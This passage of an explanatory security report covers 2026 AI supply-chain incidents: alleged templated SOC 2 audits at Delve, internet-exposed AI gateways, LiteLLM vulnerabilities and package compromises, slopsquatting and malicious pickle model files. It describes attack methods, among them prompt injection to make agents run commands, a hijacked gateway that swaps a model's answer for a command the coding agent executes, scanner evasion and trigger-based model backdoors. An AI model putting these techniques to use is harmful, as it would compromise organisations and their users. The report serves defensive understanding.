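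The Type II reports are stronger evidence. According to DeepDelver, all 259 had the same test procedures and conclusions, down to a missing word in a sentence about security incidents. They all stated that certain controls could not be tested, for example because no customer had left during the audit period. That is hard to believe of 259 companies. If each had even a 2% chance of losing a customer in that period, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be about 0.5%. Some drafts also contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its system.

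How serious this is depends largely on what the auditors did with the drafts. According to Wemoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, Delve says that it only provides software and templates, and that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. If those auditors ran their own tests and replaced the prewritten conclusions, the identical drafts would be careless but mostly harmless. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors simply signed the drafts. The signed reports and the auditors' working papers would be the best evidence of who is right.

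DeepDelver also describes how their own company passed. Some employees had done none of the required steps, such as security training, and Delve allegedly filled in the evidence for them. Delve's platform also let the company publish a web page listing its security measures before it had done any work. DeepDelver writes that more than half of the listed measures did not exist, but the page helped the company win deals, and the company kept quiet about the errors. Several large customers never looked at the audit report. Others asked detailed questions that the company couldn't answer honestly, and it lost some of those deals. Buyers who only wanted to see a report got very little protection.

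On April 3, Delve's founders denied the allegations and called them a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They said the posts relied on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve offered all customers free repeat audits and penetration tests and said it would continue operating. These events do not establish whether the original audits were genuine.

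LiteLLM obtained its SOC 2 report through Delve. After attackers published tampered versions of its software in March 2026, LiteLLM left Delve and announced that it would get certified again through a competitor, Vanta. The plaintiffs in the Texas lawsuit, who are suing Delve, LiteLLM's maker and Mercor (which was not a Delve customer), treat the switch as an implicit admission that the earlier certification was inadequate. The switch is weak evidence of that, since LiteLLM had good reason to distance itself from Delve whether or not the allegations were true. Even a genuine audit might not have prevented the attack.

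According to ComplianceHub's account of the lawsuits from spring 2026, no defendant had been found liable. In late May, Chio still described the allegations against Delve as unproven.

### How the accounting profession responded

In October 2026, the AICPA proposed new criteria for auditors to use in SOC 2 reports, with comments open until January 15, 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). It also announced a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

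The AICPA had already tightened the checks on auditors in May, through the peer reviews in which accountants examine other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which does not mention Delve, explains that looking at one SOC 2 audit is often not enough. When reviewers see signs of trouble, such as unreasonably short timelines, the guidance suggests comparing several audits, often about five. A firm's audits fail to meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments and tests are identical because the firm did not tailor them to each client. The firm may then have to change its procedures or let outsiders review its work.

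This comparison could reveal the kind of copying DeepDelver alleges, but it may come late. A new accounting firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, according to Lema, which sells vendor-risk software. Until then, enrolment shows only that the firm has joined the programme, though customers may take it as a sign of quality.

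## AI services exposed to the internet with weak default settings

Buyers have trouble judging a vendor's security, but anyone can test part of it in seconds by sending an unauthenticated request to the vendor's gateway. Some gateways respond when they should reject the request, often because nobody changed the default settings.

### Why new AI tools start out open

Developers usually try an AI tool on their own computer first, where a login is inconvenient and protects very little. Many tools therefore have no login until the user adds one. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists several, including Flowise and Langflow, which developers use to assemble AI applications from ready-made blocks, and Ollama, which runs models on the user's machine. These tools become exposed to attack when someone moves them to a public server and forgets to add a login.

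Ollama is fairly safe by default because, after installation, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). But its local interface requires no login. If an owner opens it to the internet, perhaps so that a colleague can use it from home, anyone can run the models on the server, copy them or add new ones.

Other tools have a login with a well-known default key. LiteLLM, the gateway software that attackers used to get into Mercor, has a master key that gives full control, and some owners never replace the default. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that LiteLLM used to treat every caller as an administrator if the owner set up no login at all.

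Test functions are a less obvious weakness. LiteLLM lets users test a new connector before saving it. Some connectors are programs that run on the gateway's own machine, so testing one means starting it. Older versions of LiteLLM started whatever program the request named. Wiz warns that any tool that tests connectors this way is vulnerable if an attacker can reach the test function.

This is hard to fix completely because the feature is meant to start programs. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* calls it "a trade-off, not a bug". LiteLLM allows only administrators to add such connectors and restricts which commands they can use. In version 1.88.0, Obsidian Security could still use an administrator's account to run commands of its choice with the highest privileges.

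### How many services are open

Researchers count exposed services by sending a short request to many internet addresses and identifying the software from the replies. Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, and 9.6% of them accepted the default master key or needed no login. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* dates the scan to February 2026, seven months before Wiz published the analysis, so the share may have changed since.

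*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had a login at the level of the web connection. This broader count looks much worse than Wiz's, but a service without that kind of login may still require a key before it does any work. Wiz's figure is therefore better evidence of how many gateways a stranger could use, though it covers only one product.

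The security company Censys found that AI-related infrastructure exposed on the internet grew by 63% in nine months (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). The number of AI tools in use has also grown, and an exposed tool may still have a secure login, so the increase doesn't show that owners have become more careless.

On November 10, 2026, Rapid7, another security company, read the lists of models on 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outside access in 4,209 of them (54.8%). Cornelißen reports that 3,091 servers had entries with odd marker names, some of which included the server's own address, and 1,817 had models that came from a bare numerical address. The true share could be lower, because owners could have added some of these models themselves, or higher, because a stranger who only ran the existing models would leave nothing in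 the list.

In the largest recent count for connectors, the security company OX examined 15,465 MCP servers, the programs that connectors talk to, in public marketplaces. OX found that the marketplaces did no vetting, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some entries pointed to expired web domains, which a stranger could buy to receive whatever agents send there. Others used consumer tunnels, which make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Because the count comes from marketplace listings rather than a scan, it can include servers that nobody uses, and it misses those that companies never listed.

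Scans also both overstate and understate exposure. One company may own dozens of the addresses, and some of the servers are researchers' decoys or empty test machines. Scanners miss services behind a firewall, which an attacker already inside the company's network can still reach.

### What attackers did to decoy servers

Wiz ran honeypots for 90 days to see what attackers do with exposed AI services. A honeypot is a decoy server that imitates a real service and records what visitors do. The honeypots imitated tools including LiteLLM, Flowise, Langflow, Ollama, the ChromaDB database and LangChain, a toolkit for building agents.

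Some attackers targeted LiteLLM's connectors. They bypassed a faulty login with a one-character token, or used the test function to start a script that installed a cryptominer, which uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. The script then sent the reply a working connector would send, so that the test seemed to succeed, and deleted the miner's files while the miner kept running in memory.

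Other attackers tried prompt injection on tools such as LangChain and Flowise, hoping that an agent behind them could run commands. They couldn't see the agent's output, so they had it contact an address they controlled to confirm that the command had run. In the successful attacks, they ultimately deployed a cryptominer. Wiz did not capture the prompts but reconstructed them from the commands that ran and from published attack guides, so the evidence that prompt injection caused these break-ins is indirect.

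Attackers adapted to the product they had broken into. On LiteLLM, they read the master key from the running program's memory because it wasn't stored on disk. They also asked the model behind the gateway for its name, which would help them decide whether to steal the key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on. On a Langflow honeypot, one attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the one that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates.

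The attackers mostly wanted credentials, computing power and free use of models. Wiz can't tell from its honeypots how many real firms the attackers breached. It published no count of attacks, and a few people with automated tools could have made most of them. A honeypot also has no customers, so it gives little idea of what the same attackers would do with a shop's order records. Wiz sells products that find exposed AI services, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. But the attackers clearly had tools written for the AI products they attacked, so the owner of an open server can't assume it will go unnoticed.

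### Why one gateway holds so many keys

Keeping every supplier's key in one gateway lets a company set budgets and switch between models easily, but a thief who breaks into the gateway could steal all the keys at once. LiteLLM, one such gateway, can connect to more than 100 model suppliers and, according to Wiz's data, is in about a third of cloud environments.

An attacker who controls the gateway's machine gets every supplier's key. Keys in the settings file are in plain text, according to Obsidian Security. LiteLLM encrypts the keys in its database, but the secret that decrypts them is on the same machine. The attacker can also read the prompts and answers that pass through the gateway, and gets the connectors' access tokens if the gateway manages them.

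LLMjacking is the theft of paid access to an AI model. The thief sends requests through a stolen key or an open gateway, and the owner gets the bill. In *CVE-2026-42208*, written for the security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) says that a single record in a gateway's database often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending cap. In the earlier example, the lamp shop's vendor had $144,000 a year left after paying for models and hosting, or $12,000 a month. A thief who ran up $10,000 on one key would wipe out most of a month's margin. If that reached the key's spending cap, the assistant might also stop answering in all 300 shops.

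LLMjacking is expensive but fairly easy to notice, because the charges appear on a bill. An attacker who quietly changes a model's answers could do more damage. Obsidian Security demonstrated this by sending Claude Code's requests through a gateway it had taken over. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway replaced the model's answer with a command, and Claude Code ran it, which gave the attacker control of the developer's computer.

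### LiteLLM's flaws in 2026

Researchers found many flaws in LiteLLM in 2026. The table lists some of the most serious, with their numbers in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | What an attacker needed | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Key check (CVE-2026-42208) | A connection to the gateway | Read the database, including stored keys |
| Connector test (CVE-2026-42271) | A login, or a second flaw that removed the need for one | Run commands on the server |
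| Connector login (CVE-2026-59822) | Any made-up token | Use connectors that were open to all users |
| User permissions (CVE-2026-47101, 47102 and 40217) | An ordinary user's account | Become an administrator and run code |
| File access (CVE-2026-145672) | A connection to the gateway | Read files |

The flaw in the key check was an SQL injection, which web developers have known how to prevent for decades. LiteLLM pasted the key from each request into a database query, so a caller who sent query text instead of a key could make the database return other records. The query ran before LiteLLM had authenticated the caller, so a strong master key gave no protection.

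The connector login was insecure because LiteLLM accepted tokens from outside services such as GitHub as well as its own keys. When it didn't recognise a token, it opened a session without checking the token, on the assumption that another service would. Shriki reports that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of gateways on the internet.

The connector test originally required a login. The security company Horizon3.ai then showed in *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* that attackers could bypass the login through a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM depends on. Few gateway owners would have known that their gateway used Starlette. According to Wiz, outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combine the two flaws, which suggests that at least some of the targets were real organisations.

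CISA, the American cyber-security agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It added the key-check flaw on May 8 and set a May 11 deadline for action, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*. It added the connector-test flaw in June, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). It had also listed the connector-login flaw by early September. A listing means that CISA has evidence of attacks, but does not show how many succeeded.

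In October, Palmer's *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (2026) reported on two more flaws. One let an account with read-only rights rewrite the gateway's settings, and Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes how. The file-access flaw, which became public on December 6, could be exploited without a login, and OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10* (2026) gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

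Researchers examine LiteLLM closely because it is popular, so its long list of flaws doesn't prove that it is worse than its rivals. In August CISA also listed a flaw in Langflow that let attackers run code without logging in, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA's seven additions on September 2 included flaws in LiteLLM, Starlette and the automation tool Kestra (eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026)). Obsidian Security observes that much of this software repeats old web bugs. AI mainly makes these bugs more harmful, because exploiting them can give attackers access to valuable keys and powerful agents.

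### The race to install a patch

Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit the key-check flaw 36 hours and seven minutes after the warning appeared in GitHub's global database on April 24. The attacker directly targeted the three tables that hold LiteLLM's own keys, the suppliers' keys and the gateway's settings. When a table name in lower case returned nothing, the attacker retried with the capital letters that LiteLLM uses. Clark concludes that the attacker had read LiteLLM's public source code or had help from a language model. Sysdig saw no later use of stolen keys and does not claim that the attack succeeded.

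Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable installations every 14 days. After t days, the share still open is

2^(−t/14)

After 36 hours, this is 93%. The 36-hour figure is slightly misleading because LiteLLM had published the warning on its own project page on April 20, more than five days before the attack. The table shows both starting points.

| Time to patch half of what remains | Open after 36 hours | Open after 5.3 days |
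|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 93% | 77% |
| 7 days | 86% | 59% |
| 1 day | 35% | 3% |

To get the share of unpatched installations down to 10% within 36 hours, owners would have to patch half of the remaining ones every 11 hours. Few companies could do that without automatic updates. Waiting for CISA to list the flaw would have been much too slow, since it did so two weeks after the warning reached the global database. At that point, half of the installations in the example would still be unpatched.

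These percentages show how many installations an attacker could have exploited, which is more than were attacked. Sysdig thinks a single operator made the attempts it saw, and many gateways are not reachable from the internet. The 14 days are also an assumption. In practice, patching usually slows over time because some installations are not maintained.

LiteLLM's developers sensibly released the fix before the warning, so that users could install it as soon as they read the warning. But the software is open source, so attackers can read a fix as soon as it appears in the code. Wiz says that they often start building attacks then, before the flaw has a CVE number. Attackers may therefore have already started by the time a user who waits for the warning installs the fix.

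Installing every new version immediately is also risky. LiteLLM went from version 1.83 in April to 1.107 in October, about one step a week, and attackers had tampered with version 1.107.0 (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). An owner can avoid much of this dilemma by keeping the gateway on an internal network, where strangers can't reach it while the owner decides whether to update.

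### What the developers say

LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, write in *Security Update* that the practical impact of the key-check flaw depends on an installation's configuration, network exposure, database permissions and stored data. They are right that a gateway on a private network was much safer. But it was not unusual for an owner to put a gateway on the internet and rely on its login, which is where the flaw was.

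People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. LiteLLM can forward requests to any address an administrator enters, including internal ones, and Wiz found that an attacker with administrator rights could use this to steal the server's cloud credentials. Shriki writes that this isn't considered a vulnerability, so it received no fix. That is reasonable if only trusted people are administrators, but anyone can get administrator rights on a gateway that still accepts the default master key.

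Developers can fairly expect users to configure a firewall, because only the user knows who needs access. They have less reason to rely on users to replace a default key, because the installer could easily create a random key for each new installation, while a warning in the manual works only if every owner reads it.

The developers have responded unevenly to reports. Obsidian Security reported the three user-permission flaws on February 19, 2026, and the developers released a first patch for the most dangerous one within five days. They then left Obsidian's messages unanswered for six weeks. They released the complete set of fixes on April 25, 65 days after the report.

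## How a compromised package or model file reaches other firms

To exploit a flaw in LiteLLM, an attacker has to find gateways that still have it and attack them one at a time. An attacker who can publish a malicious version of LiteLLM has an easier job, because other companies' machines download and run it. This works even on gateways that outsiders can't reach, and in companies that don't know they use LiteLLM.

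### How a download becomes a breach

Whenever a developer at the lamp shop's vendor changes the assistant, a build machine builds a new copy of the application. It reads a list of the packages the application needs and downloads them from PyPI, the public package registry for Python. If the list names a package without a version number, the machine normally downloads the newest version. Each package has its own list of packages it needs, so the machine downloads those too, and then the ones they need. A vendor that picked 20 packages can easily end up with 200, and probably no one there has read the code of the other 180.

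The malicious code then has to run. An attacker can put it in the package's ordinary code, where it runs when the application loads the package, or in a start-up file. When Python starts, it checks its packages folder for files ending in .pth. These files normally list other places to find code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". A package that adds such a file can run its code whenever any Python program starts on that machine, even one that doesn't use the package.

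Build machines are good places to steal credentials because they need keys to fetch private code and upload the finished application. The keys are often in settings files or in environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to each program. Malware running with the same rights as the build can read the keys and send them to the attacker.

The attacker can then use the keys from anywhere. A cloud company that receives a valid key has little reason to suspect that the sender isn't its customer. If the vendor's machine also held the connector's token for the lamp shop's order database, the attacker could look up the address of the customer's brother without accessing the shop's own systems. And if one of the keys can publish packages, the attacker can add the same malware to the victim's package and repeat the attack on that package's users.

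Long lists of dependencies add up. Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance of compromising any given package in a year, independently of the others. The chance that they compromise at least one of 200 packages is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

With only the 20 packages that the vendor picked, the chance of at least one compromise would be 2%. Real compromises are not independent, because attackers can often use a key stolen through one package to compromise the next. At the same 0.1% risk per package, this lowers the chance of at least one compromise below 18% but makes several compromises at once more likely.

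The malicious version harms the vendor only if the vendor downloads the package while that version is available, which may be for an hour or two. The table shows the yearly chance of this for a company that uses 200 packages and whose build machine fetches the newest version of each at regular intervals.

| How often the machine fetches new versions | Malicious version available for 40 minutes | Available for two hours |
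|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| Once a day | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Once an hour | 12% | 18% |

A company that builds its software every hour runs nearly the full risk of installing a compromised package, while one that updates weekly mostly avoids it. Companies can also pin packages to exact versions so that nothing changes until someone decides to update, but pinned packages don't receive security patches in the meantime.

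### The March compromise of LiteLLM

The first attack on LiteLLM's packages in 2026 began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Companies often run it automatically on their build machines. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua Security's automated accounts to release a poisoned version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. A company that requested an older version by its label could still get the poisoned one.

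Over the next four days TeamPCP released a worm that spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and compromised KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx. Integrity360 (2026) adds that the group registered a web address resembling LiteLLM's, where it could send stolen data without attracting much attention. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* found that the malware later placed in LiteLLM collected the same data as the malware in KICS and used the same methods to stay on a machine.

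LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a security scanner that had been poisoned. The scanner exposed the token LiteLLM uses to publish to PyPI, and on March 24 TeamPCP used it to release malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, thirteen minutes apart. PyPI (2026) traces malicious releases of a second package, telnyx, to the same exposure. TeamPCP did not need to find a flaw in LiteLLM's code or trick its developers, because the scanner already had access to the publishing token.

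The second version added a start-up file, and a mistake in that file exposed the attack. The malware started another Python program to do its work, which triggered the start-up file again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon, whose machine had frozen, traced the problem to the new LiteLLM package and published the findings. McMahon had never chosen to install LiteLLM, which, according to HackerNoon (2026), had arrived as a transitive dependency of a code editor plugin. Without the mistake, the malware could have kept collecting keys for much longer.

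Sources disagree about how long the two malicious versions were available. LiteLLM (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives at least two hours. Integrity360 dates the discovery to 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first malicious version appeared. That is hard to reconcile with 40 minutes unless PyPI had blocked the packages before anyone identified the malware, so the longer figure seems more likely. The difference matters because Sonatype puts LiteLLM's downloads at three million a day across all versions, or about 83,000 in 40 minutes and 250,000 in two hours.

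Not all LiteLLM users were exposed. Many run it from a Docker image, a ready-made bundle of a program and everything it needs. Dholakia and Jaffer reported that the official image was unaffected because it used pinned versions.

### Who was harmed in March

Mercor is the clearest named victim. It said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise, but didn't identify in its statement the credential that gave access to its systems. The people whose records Mercor held were third parties, and most had probably never heard of LiteLLM.

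At least one other large breach came from the same campaign. CERT-EU, the security team for the European Union's institutions, reported in April that attackers had entered the European Commission's Amazon cloud account with a key stolen through Trivy. That breach did not involve LiteLLM.

Much larger numbers appeared in August, when the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock analysed files the attackers had captured. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the data contained credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, including Cisco, Samsung, Amazon Web Services, Deutsche Bahn and the London Stock Exchange Group. It also reports that the attack compromised 434,000 build pipelines, the automated sequences that turn code into a finished program.

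That last figure appears to be a misreading. *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attackers captured roughly 434,000 files and that the totals "are not a victim count". *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives Hudson Rock's tally as 433,909 files, 118,829 of them from build machines, and 2,488 business domains. A busy company may run hundreds of builds a day, each producing a new file, so even the number of files from build machines is a poor guide to how many companies lost anything.

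The count of organisations is more useful but still uncertain. Corgea (2026) notes that the files cover the wider campaign from March 19 to 24, not only LiteLLM, and that another firm, StepSecurity, counted 2,186 organisations. Finding a company's credential in the files is good evidence that the malware ran on a machine that held the credential, but it doesn't show that anyone used it, and the machine may have belonged to a contractor.

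Some of the danger lasted well beyond March. TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys in August and found they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them. A company can easily miss a key, because it has to work out which machines ran the malicious version and which keys each machine could read, then replace every key without breaking the programs that use it. A company that received LiteLLM as a transitive dependency may not know it needs to replace any keys.

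### The October compromise of LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM built a new release system with isolated environments and stricter checks, but seven months later that system built and published malware. In LiteLLM's post-mortem, security director Oliver Jensen and engineer Mateo Wang are unusually frank about how this happened.

On May 27, someone at LiteLLM committed a settings file to a public GitHub repository. It contained the master key to a running copy of LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental tool that lets AI agents propose changes to code. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. Overwriting a file on GitHub doesn't undo a leak, because people may have already copied the contents and the old version can remain available at its own URL. The key still worked on October 10, 136 days later, when an attacker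 used it to enter the platform.

The platform needed a GitHub token for its agents to submit their changes. Wang explains that LiteLLM had given it the organisation owner's unrestricted personal token instead of a token for a separate account with few rights. The attacker now controlled every LiteLLM repository. Two-factor authentication did not stop the attacker, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the owner has passed that check.

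That same evening the attacker used LiteLLM's build service to steal two engineers' tokens. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker added commits to temporary branches, ran build jobs that sent out the tokens, and deleted the job records minutes later. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models, then waited eleven days before publishing anything.

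The release took place early in the morning in California, where LiteLLM has its office. All times are in UTC.

| Time on October 21 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker switches off protections and points the release system at a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI" |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
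| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the version, after 1 hour and 44 minutes |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images, after 2 hours and 34 minutes |

The Docker images stayed up longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them. Using the Docker image did not protect users this time. The attacker had also replaced the images behind general labels such as "latest", so users could receive version 1.107.0 without asking for it.

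Publishing a LiteLLM release normally takes an authorised engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it, so stolen tokens alone aren't enough. But in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that it could release versions and bug fixes more often, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

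The hurried decision to relax the rule probably made the attack harder to detect, but LiteLLM would have been vulnerable anyway. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker held the owner's token and could have relaxed or removed the rule themselves. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens because this left fewer suspicious entries in the logs. Without slowing LiteLLM's releases much, revoking one key in May would have closed the attacker's route, and a token with narrower rights would have limited the damage.

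The malware again used a start-up file. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) lists what the malware collected, including cloud tokens, private keys, browser data and the login files of AI coding tools. On machines that ran LiteLLM as a gateway, it also looked for the saved keys of model suppliers. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, describes a second start-up file with a backdoor that checked a GitHub page for new instructions every hour. Removing the package might not be enough if the attacker had already used the backdoor to install something else.

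*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. As in March, this figure doesn't show how many companies downloaded the package, because one company's build machines can download it many times in an hour. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials could reach. This is the best evidence that the theft worked on real victims, and it suggests that the attacker wanted free use of models. By October 26, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

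Both attacks used stolen publishing tokens and malware in a popular package, methods that work on any software. AI had more to do with how the attackers got in and what they targeted. In October, they got in through an experimental agent tool to which LiteLLM had given far more power than it needed, and in both cases they chose a package that sits beside other companies' model keys. LiteLLM is also a common part of agent toolkits, so it reaches many developers who didn't choose to install it.

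A company can avoid some of this risk by using fewer packages. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of which was the official package of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models but was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service instead of installing the package. Its developers had to write and maintain a little more code, but they didn't have to rely on the security of Mistral's release system.

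### Packages chosen by AI coding tools

Developers increasingly leave the choice of packages to AI coding tools. These tools sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, because a language model produces a plausible package name the same way it produces other text. An attacker who guesses the name can register a package under it and wait for someone to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting.

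Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often language models recommend software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the recommended packages against the registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Together, the models produced 205,474 different nonexistent package names.

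An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if a model produces it again for someone else. One study took 500 prompts that had led to invented packages and reran each one ten times. The same invented name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore find good names to register by asking a model the questions that developers ask.

These figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier and shouldn't be applied to the coding agents of late 2026. An agent that tries to install an invented package usually gets an error and can correct itself, but if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds.

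One experiment shows that people install packages whose names AI models made up. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package named "huggingface-cli", so he uploaded an empty package with that name. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba's public instructions for one of its projects included a step to install it. The package was harmless and Lanyado had chosen an especially believable name, so the experiment shows that such an attack is possible but does not measure how often attackers succeed.

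In 2026, the security company ReversingLabs reported on the PromptMink campaign, which it linked to North Korean hackers. It found that the hackers had published packages for cryptocurrency developers that contained no malware but listed a malicious package as a dependency. When a registry removed the malicious package, the hackers could replace it and keep the harmless one, along with the download count that made it look trustworthy. One malicious package, which posed as a data validation tool, entered the code of a cryptocurrency trading agent through a change that Anthropic's Claude Opus had co-written.

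PromptMink shows that a coding agent can pick a malicious package that someone has made to look legitimate. Human programmers are fooled the same way, and a single case doesn't show whether agents or humans are fooled more often. But using an agent removes a moment when a person might hesitate. Someone who adds a package by hand at least sees its name and might look at its page, while someone who approves an agent's change of several hundred lines may not notice the one line that adds a dependency.

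### Model files that run code

Many models are stored as pickle files, Python's traditional format for saving objects. A model's weights are only numbers and should be harmless to open, but a pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. One of these instructions can tell Python to call a function with given inputs. The function is supposed to help rebuild the object, but an attacker can name one that runs a command on the computer. The command runs while the file loads, and the model may work perfectly afterwards.

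Safetensors, a safer format developed by Hugging Face, stores only the model's numbers and a description of their arrangement. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for training models, has blocked most function calls in pickle files unless the user turns this protection off. But older files and programs remain in use, and some models need additional code that the user has to allow.

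Model hubs scan uploaded files for malicious content. A scanner typically looks for functions that attackers are known to use, such as those that run system commands. Python and its packages contain thousands of functions, so an attacker can look for one that has the same effect but that the scanner doesn't check for. An attacker can also evade the scanner by deliberately damaging the file. Python carries out the file's instructions in order, so a command near the start runs before Python reaches the damaged part, while a scanner that tries to read the whole file first may fail. In 2025, ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that had escaped detection this way.

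*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reviews other ways to evade scanners. A model's settings file can cause code to run even if the model file is unchanged. Attackers can also build a backdoor into the model's calculations, so that it gives manipulated answers when the input contains a certain trigger. A scanner that searches for dangerous function calls would not detect this backdoor.

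In the main part of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues examine what happens after a scanner raises a warning. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that were flagged in a public security database in January 2026 and searched for their names in public code on GitHub. The names of 3,757 models (22.1%) appeared in 5,040 projects. They also searched for newer models based on the flagged ones and for web applications on Hugging Face that mentioned the flagged models.

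| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Found there |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 projects |
| Projects that also publish packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Models that others trained further | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

A scanner flagged distilbert-student, a small text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, because loading it could run code. Nguyen and colleagues found the classifier in 449 projects and 82 web applications. One of the projects was activepieces, an automation tool that publishes Docker images containing the code that refers to the model. A company that installs activepieces would have little reason to know about the classifier.

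These counts show possible exposure, not actual breaches. The search matched names, so it would also count a project that mentions a model but never loads it. The flagged model with the most references, 976 in 350 projects, is a tiny one Hugging Face made for automated tests and is presumably harmless. Many other flagged files may also contain something potentially dangerous that nobody put there to do harm. The study doesn't report how many of the models were used in attacks.

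The 419 derivatives may not all be dangerous. Someone who trains a model further has to load it first, and malicious code in a pickle file can then run on that person's machine. But saving the result normally creates a new file without that code, so the danger may stop with the person who did the training, unless the attack is in the model's calculations or its accompanying code. Scanners had flagged 43 of the derivatives, but the true number could be higher. Most of the 24 models based on distilbert-student, for example, had not been scanned.

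Nguyen and colleagues also studied how developers load the flagged models. They used software to find recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test code. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether the file was safe. Some developers had explicitly turned on trust_remote_code, an option that allows program code supplied with a model to run.

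The absence of checks is striking, but the method detects only patterns that many projects share. It would miss a check that only a few projects perform, or a company's separate procedure for approving models. Still, if checking were normal practice, the method should have detected it. Most of these developers seem to have relied on the toolkit's default settings, which is dangerous unless those defaults are safe.

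### Products that do not name their base model

A company that wants to avoid a flagged model needs to know which model it is using. Product names often don't help, because a seller can take another company's published model (the base model), train it further and sell it under a new name.

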